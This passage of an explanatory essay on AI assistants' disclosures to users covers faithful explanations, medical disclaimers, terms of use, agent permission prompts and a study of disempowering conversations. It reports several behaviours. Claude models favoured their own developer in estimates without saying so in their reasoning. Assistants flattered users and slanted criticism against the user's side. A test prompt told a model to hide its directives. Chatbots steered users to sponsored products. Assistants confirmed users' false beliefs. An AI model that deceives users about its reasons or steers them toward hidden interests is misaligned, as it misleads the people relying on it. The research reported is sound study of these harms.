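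In a more realistic test, a user considering an investment in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their developer. Their reasoning often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely that it had changed the estimate. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a slight bias against Google. The researchers developed most of their tests on Claude models, so the comparison is not a fair ranking.

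In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to the hint test because an explanation condenses a complex computation into a few sentences, so it may leave out a hint and still describe other parts of the process correctly. They asked small models for many explanations of the same answer. With 16 attempts, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor rose to nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for two others. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in the formatting of the question.

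This is a good reason not to call every explanation false when it omits something that influenced the answer. It is less reassuring for users, who normally get one explanation. If the professor's opinion decided the answer, an explanation that doesn't mention it misleads the user, even if it is merely incomplete.

### How well people report their own reasons

Doctors' explanations are an imperfect baseline too. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often cannot observe what caused their own decisions and offer a plausible theory instead. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40% chose the one furthest to the right and only 12% the one furthest to the left. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when the researchers suggested it.

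In experiments on choice blindness, people defend choices they did not make. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) had people pick the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. People detected only about a quarter of the swaps. Some explained their choice by citing details, such as earrings, that were absent from the face they had actually chosen.

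A surgeon might therefore recommend an operation because her last patient did well, while sincerely believing that she is following the published evidence. Rejecting AI explanations because they are sometimes unfaithful would be another double standard of the kind London criticizes. But a surgeon's mistaken account of herself affects only her own patients, while one model's hidden bias can affect millions of users. Models are also easier to test, because a company can erase its model's memory and present the same patient with a different religion thousands of times, which nobody can do with a surgeon.

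### When an unfaithful explanation harms the user

Suppose the assistant recommends the heart tablet because the woman mentioned that her doctor favored it, but its explanation gives only the trial results. If the figures are correct and she can find them in the trial, she loses little, because the tablet would still help one person in 40 regardless of why the assistant recommended it.

She loses more if the hidden factor also determined which facts she saw. Betley and colleagues had users ask for research relevant to a job offer. Claude models described the research as more favorable to changing jobs when the offer came from Anthropic than when the user would be leaving Anthropic. Part of such a slant can come from which papers an assistant mentions, and checking those papers would not reveal the ones it left out.

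Flattery is material because it makes the assistant's agreement very weak evidence. If the assistant would recommend the tablet to nine out of ten people who seem to want it, whether or not it suits them, the woman learns almost nothing from its recommendation about whether it suits her. She may still count it as a second opinion and feel surer of her decision.

A company's instructions to a model can be material to a user's decision for the same reason that a surgeon's financial interest can be material to a patient's. In the test prompt from *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026), a model acting as a retirement adviser must favor one type of fund and never use phrases such as "based on my instructions". A client could verify everything the model wrote about that fund and still not know why the model favored it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*,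 Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) found that commercial influence can be strong and hard to notice. In their study, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book after a chatbot promoted it, compared with 22.4% of those using ordinary search.

Facts may not settle questions of value, so it is especially important to know whose judgment the advice reflects. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, made six models pick a side on 220 contested questions, such as whether governments should cancel student debt. In new conversations, a user leaned toward one side and asked for help thinking it through. Replies criticized only the user's side 46% of the time when the model had picked the other side, and 16% when it had picked the user's side.

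| Model | Replies that criticized only the user's side | Share of those that stated a view as the model's own |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54% | 42% |
| Grok 4.6 | 40% | 1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 29% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 27% | 9% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 19% | 0% |
| Ministral 14B | 13% | 6% |

Overall, 85% of the critical replies presented no view as the model's own. Criticism can be useful to someone who wants her opinion tested, but she would probably weigh it differently if she knew the model tended to favor the other side. Leaving out the model's own view matters less when it has little to disclose. On public policy, Claude Sonnet 5 took a strong side on only 4% of the questions when forced to choose, while Muse Glimmer did so on 73%.

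The woman can try a rough version of the hint test herself. She could ask about the tablet again in a new conversation, with any memory of earlier chats turned off, and add that she is inclined to refuse it. A different recommendation would not prove that the model was flattering her, because her reluctance is also relevant to what she should do. But if the muscle pain appears only in the second answer, the first left out something she needed to know.

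## What AI assistants in use tell people and how people respond

Few users will run such a test, so they mostly have to rely on what companies show them, such as medical disclaimers, terms of use and requests for permission. Researchers have begun to count these disclosures in commercial products and measure how people respond to them.

### Medical disclaimers since 2022

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, asked 17 language models 500 health questions, three times each. The questions came from what people type into search engines and symptom checkers. They counted the answers that included a disclaimer that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice. On average, 26.3% of answers from 2022 models included one, compared with 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024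 models and 0.97% for 2025 models.

The 2022 figure is unreliable because it comes from only one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but there is little doubt about the 2025 figure. Two of the four models from 2025, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, never gave a disclaimer. The paper also reports a fall for medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the second percentage doesn't fit the results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash added disclaimers to 68.8% of its answers about chest X-rays and more than a quarter of those about mammograms and skin. Even if the other three models gave none, the average for the four 2025 models would be about 10%.

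Advice such as "I suggest you consult your physician" did not count as a disclaimer in this audit. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, counted both kinds of warning in 35,055 answers from 41 models to questions about 19 invented mental health cases. Only 11% of the answers included a not-a-doctor disclaimer, but 85% advised consulting a professional. When the question came from someone describing their own symptoms, nearly all the models usually gave this advice, while their use of disclaimers varied enormously:

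| Model | Answers to patients that advised seeing a professional | Answers to patients with a not-a-doctor disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 93% | 1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 28% |
| Grok 4.6 | 100% | 40% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 99% | 91% |

A language model counted the answers that advised seeing a professional. In a sample that people also checked, the model found this advice in 85% of answers and the people found it in 74%, so the true share may be somewhat lower than the model's count. But Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, found the same pattern with 227 real patients' questions. Of 908 answers from four models, 97% indicated that the patient should consult a medical professional.

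Other audits found many more disclaimers than Sharma's did, which suggests that the rate depends heavily on the questions asked and on what counts as a disclaimer. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-4o included a disclaimer in 96.9% of its answers about hip X-rays of children with cerebral palsy. Sharma and colleagues found that the May 2024 version of GPT-4o included one in 11.7% of its answers about mammograms, and the November version in none. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026) found disclaimers in 82.8% of text answers about back pain, but in only 28% of answers about images.

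### Useful warnings and empty ones

The woman considering the heart tablet has lost very little from the fall in disclaimers. Even in 2022, GPT-3.5 Turbo attached one to only 0.3% of its answers about drug safety and interactions, compared with 80.7% of those about mental health. She also already knows that the assistant is not a doctor. The fall probably matters more to people who use an assistant as a therapist. In the study of mental health support described earlier, users and clinicians wanted to hear about a system's limits before a user became deeply involved.

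A disclaimer would be most useful if it appeared mainly on the answers most likely to be wrong. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested this with ten invented eye emergencies. It found almost no correlation between how often DeepSeek R1's answers about a case included a disclaimer and how often they were potentially harmful. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* found that warnings seemed to depend more on changes to the chatbots than on the patient's complaint, and suggested that the warnings may protect companies from liability.

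Advice to see a doctor is more informative, though models give it too often. All four models that Reis and colleagues tested gave more urgent advice in more urgent cases. About a third of the questions described problems that people could at first treat themselves, but GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3 usually told those patients to see a doctor too. If patients get the same advice about a rash that will clear up and a rash that needs treatment, the advice doesn't help them tell which one they have.

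Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is. Adapting the disclaimer is a better idea than including one in every answer, but a warning that said what the assistant did not know would help even more. If the assistant told the woman that it did not know how well her kidneys worked, she would know what to ask her doctor. Audits that search for stock phrases cannot show how often assistants give such specific warnings.

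A cautious answer can also leave out a material option. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug the US Food and Drug Administration has approved for binge-eating disorder. Flathers and colleagues found that 92% of answers included the drug when a clinician described a patient with the disorder and asked what the model would recommend, but only 18% included it when a person described the same problem as their own. The share rose to 79% when the person asked specifically about medication.

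There may be sensible reasons for this gap, since a patient cannot prescribe the drug and the clinician's version of the case named the diagnosis. But a patient who doesn't know that a drug exists may never ask about medication. The UK Supreme Court raised this objection to the Scottish rulings in *Montgomery*. An assistant could mention the drug in one sentence and leave the details to a doctor.

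### Experiments on medical disclaimers

Few researchers have tested whether disclaimers change what people do about their health. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), Zhou, Tu and colleagues had 500 American adults read the same five health conversations with a chatbot. One group saw only the line "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of the chat. The others first worked through a set of cards about the risks of language models, each with an example of a bad answer to a health question.

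Average trust in AI for health information was 3.13 out of 5 with the standard line alone and 2.73 after the cards. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks. But people who had read the cards were no more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot (3.85 out of 5, compared with 3.97). Adding an explanation of how language models work made no significant difference to either result.

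Warnings may be most helpful to users who already know about AI and so need them least. After reading the cards, people who had done well on a short quiz about AI felt more confident about when to rely on it, while people who disliked analytical thinking felt less confident.

Every group in this experiment saw some kind of warning, so it cannot show whether "AI can make mistakes" has any effect. Zhou and colleagues also measured attitudes and did not test whether anyone became better at telling good answers from bad ones. Lower trust would protect people from bad answers, but it could equally put them off good ones.

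Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people about 15 chatbot answers on common health problems. Disclaimers were not consistently linked to whether participants wanted a second opinion. The answers also differed in accuracy and tone, so this is weak evidence about the effect of disclaimers. For a headache with disturbed vision, 35.7% of participants accepted an inaccurate answer, although the researchers judged its accuracy without asking a clinician.

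In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), people generally found advice credible despite its disclaimer, and where the disclaimer appeared made no significant difference. The best evidence for disclaimers is still the earlier finding that a disclaimer kept on the screen can reduce overreliance, though the benefit seems to vary with the task and the user.

### Terms of use in a court case

Terms of use are a clearer example of liability cover, because a company can rely on them after something has gone wrong. OpenAI did so in *Raine v. OpenAI*. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, filed the suit in a California court in August 2025. They argued that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that OpenAI had failed to warn users about the chatbot's dangers.

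OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. According to Asianet Newsable, the company said in its filing that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used ChatGPT. It also argued, in a passage quoted by Futurism, that any harm was due at least partly to his "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT.

*OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, on 1001rss, lists several of the terms OpenAI cited in its defense. Users under 18 need a parent's or guardian's consent, and nobody may use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, or bypass its safety measures. The company also relied on a clause limiting its liability. Carrier Management (2025) reports that the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and criticized OpenAI for blaming the teenager, Adam, when he had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

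These are the two sides' arguments, and they do not establish what caused his death. But they show how a term can be almost useless as information and still be valuable to the company. A person in crisis cannot learn how to get help from a rule against using a chatbot for self-harm. He is also unlikely to have read the rule, since hardly anyone opens such terms. But the company can cite it in court to argue that the user was at fault.

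According to the family's lawsuit, ChatGPT also gave Adam a suicide hotline number several times. That is a much better disclosure because it appears when a person may need it and gives them something to do. His parents say, however, that he could easily get past the warnings. The age rule may have some value too if parents know about it.

Many patients wrongly believe that a hospital consent form stops them from suing. A user who believed the same about a chatbot's terms would be closer to the company's position, though a judge may not accept that position.

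### Permission prompts in AI agents

Agents ask users for something much closer to consent. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was designed to ask users before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests.

That figure alone does not show that people are careless. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a user who reads each one closely will approve 97 of them. The same announcement describes a more revealing experiment. A research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks with the agent, and replaced one ordinary request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% once a tester had seen at least 50 requests.

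The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also had a reason to publicize the result, because it was promoting an automated check that reviews actions in the user's place. But the decline within a session fits what Anthropic had earlier called "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and a lack of interest in the project doesn't easily explain it alone.

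Users behaved very differently when Claude Code showed them a plan for the whole task, rejecting 39% of plans. Some of these rejections may have been requests for small changes. Still, a plan describes the result in terms the user cares about, before the work starts. The fiftieth request to run a command interrupts her with a technical detail she may not understand. Her click meets the requirement for approval, but it barely counts as authorization in Faden and Beauchamp's stronger sense.

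Replacing a user's approval clicks with an automated check may prevent more accidents, but the check cannot consent for her. It might stop an agent from sending her bank password to a stranger. But it is still up to her whether an online pharmacy may see her medical history, so the agent should ask her when it presents its plan.

### Conversations in which users may lose their own judgment

The largest study of how people use an assistant for personal decisions covers 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, two of whom worked at Anthropic, looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, with value judgments that were not really theirs, or with actions that went against their values. They call this "disempowerment potential". The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the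 study:

| Type | Example | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant confirms a user's belief that people are spying on her | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user relies on the assistant to decide whether her partner is a bad person | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user sends her partner messages that the assistant wrote, word for word | 1 in 50 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 6,000 |

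Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health and wellness, but under 1% of those about software. Severe cases are rare, but chatbots have very many users. At the same rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

In most of these conversations, nobody had pressured the user. People asked "what should I do" or "am I wrong", and they usually accepted the answer. Much of the false belief came from assistants agreeing too readily with what users already thought. Telling users that an AI had written the answer would do little about this, because they already knew and wanted its opinion anyway.

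A person can ask for an opinion without losing autonomy. *Who's in Charge?* distinguishes deference from disempowerment, much as Faden and Beauchamp allow a patient to leave decisions to her doctor. But a transcript seldom shows what a user values. If the woman asks the assistant to decide about the tablet, she may have thought it through and chosen to delegate, or she may have stopped thinking about her sore joints.

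The researchers therefore also looked for signs that something had actually gone wrong. They found signs of people adopting false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and of people acting against their own values in 0.018%. Some users regretted sending a message Claude had drafted and made comments such as "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because a person who regrets a decision may never return to the same chat to say so.

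### How users rated those conversations

To study satisfaction, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when users showed signs of having acted on Claude's value judgments or scripts and regretted it. But when users had apparently adopted false beliefs, the share stayed above average.

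A company that relied on ratings would therefore notice some of the regret and miss most of the false beliefs. Hospitals have the same problem with satisfaction surveys. People who choose to rate a chat may also differ from other users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer to the same question.

Ratings matter because companies use human preferences to train their models. The researchers took a system that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers and tested it on 360 invented conversations in which a user invited the assistant to take over. Choosing the answers that this system scored highest had little effect on how many replies were disempowering. This part of training therefore did not reward such replies outright, but it did little to prevent them.

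In the rated sample, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not say why. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

### How far to trust the classifier

All these rates depend on the judgment of AI models. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. When the researchers compared its ratings with people's, more than 95% were within one level.

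Agreement within one level is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A classifier that always answered "mild" would pass whenever the human rating was none, mild or moderate. Small errors also matter a great deal for rare events. If Opus wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe for reality distortion, those mistakes would account for 0.05 percentage points of the reported 0.076%. The reported rate could also be too low, since the first filter missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations.

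The researchers acknowledge that their method does not give precise rates. The comparisons between topics are more reliable, because only a very uneven pattern of errors could make relationship advice look more than eight times as risky as programming. It would still help if outsiders repeated the study with another company's model as the judge and interviewed users about what they had wanted. The results may also differ for other assistants.

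### What companies promise

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document, describes how the company wants its models to behave. When it released an earlier version, OpenAI promised that its models would "empower users to make their own best decisions" and avoid "steering users with an agenda". OpenAI also explains that its models generally follow instructions even when some people would disagree with the result, because if they obeyed only the instructions the company thought good for society, OpenAI would be settling moral questions for everyone.

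In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values, one of which is human agency. The spec now treats a user's instructions as usually the clearest signal of what she values. This works well when she asks for a list of side effects but is less helpful when she says "tell me what to do", a common instruction in the Claude conversations. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic also asks Claude not to manipulate people and to protect their ability to reason for themselves.

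These documents describe what companies intend, but tests of the models have had mixed results. In the investment test described earlier, Claude models favored their own developer and GPT models did not. The companies make very similar promises, and no one could have predicted either result from them.

Advertising would give an assistant a more obvious agenda. When OpenAI announced ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, it promised to label them, keep them separate from answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT wrote. The next month, Anthropic said Claude would remain ad-free. Users can see whether an ad is labeled, but they cannot tell from one conversation whether an advertiser has influenced the answer above it. Researchers could check by asking thousands of questions about a product before and after its maker starts advertising and comparing how often the assistant recommends it.
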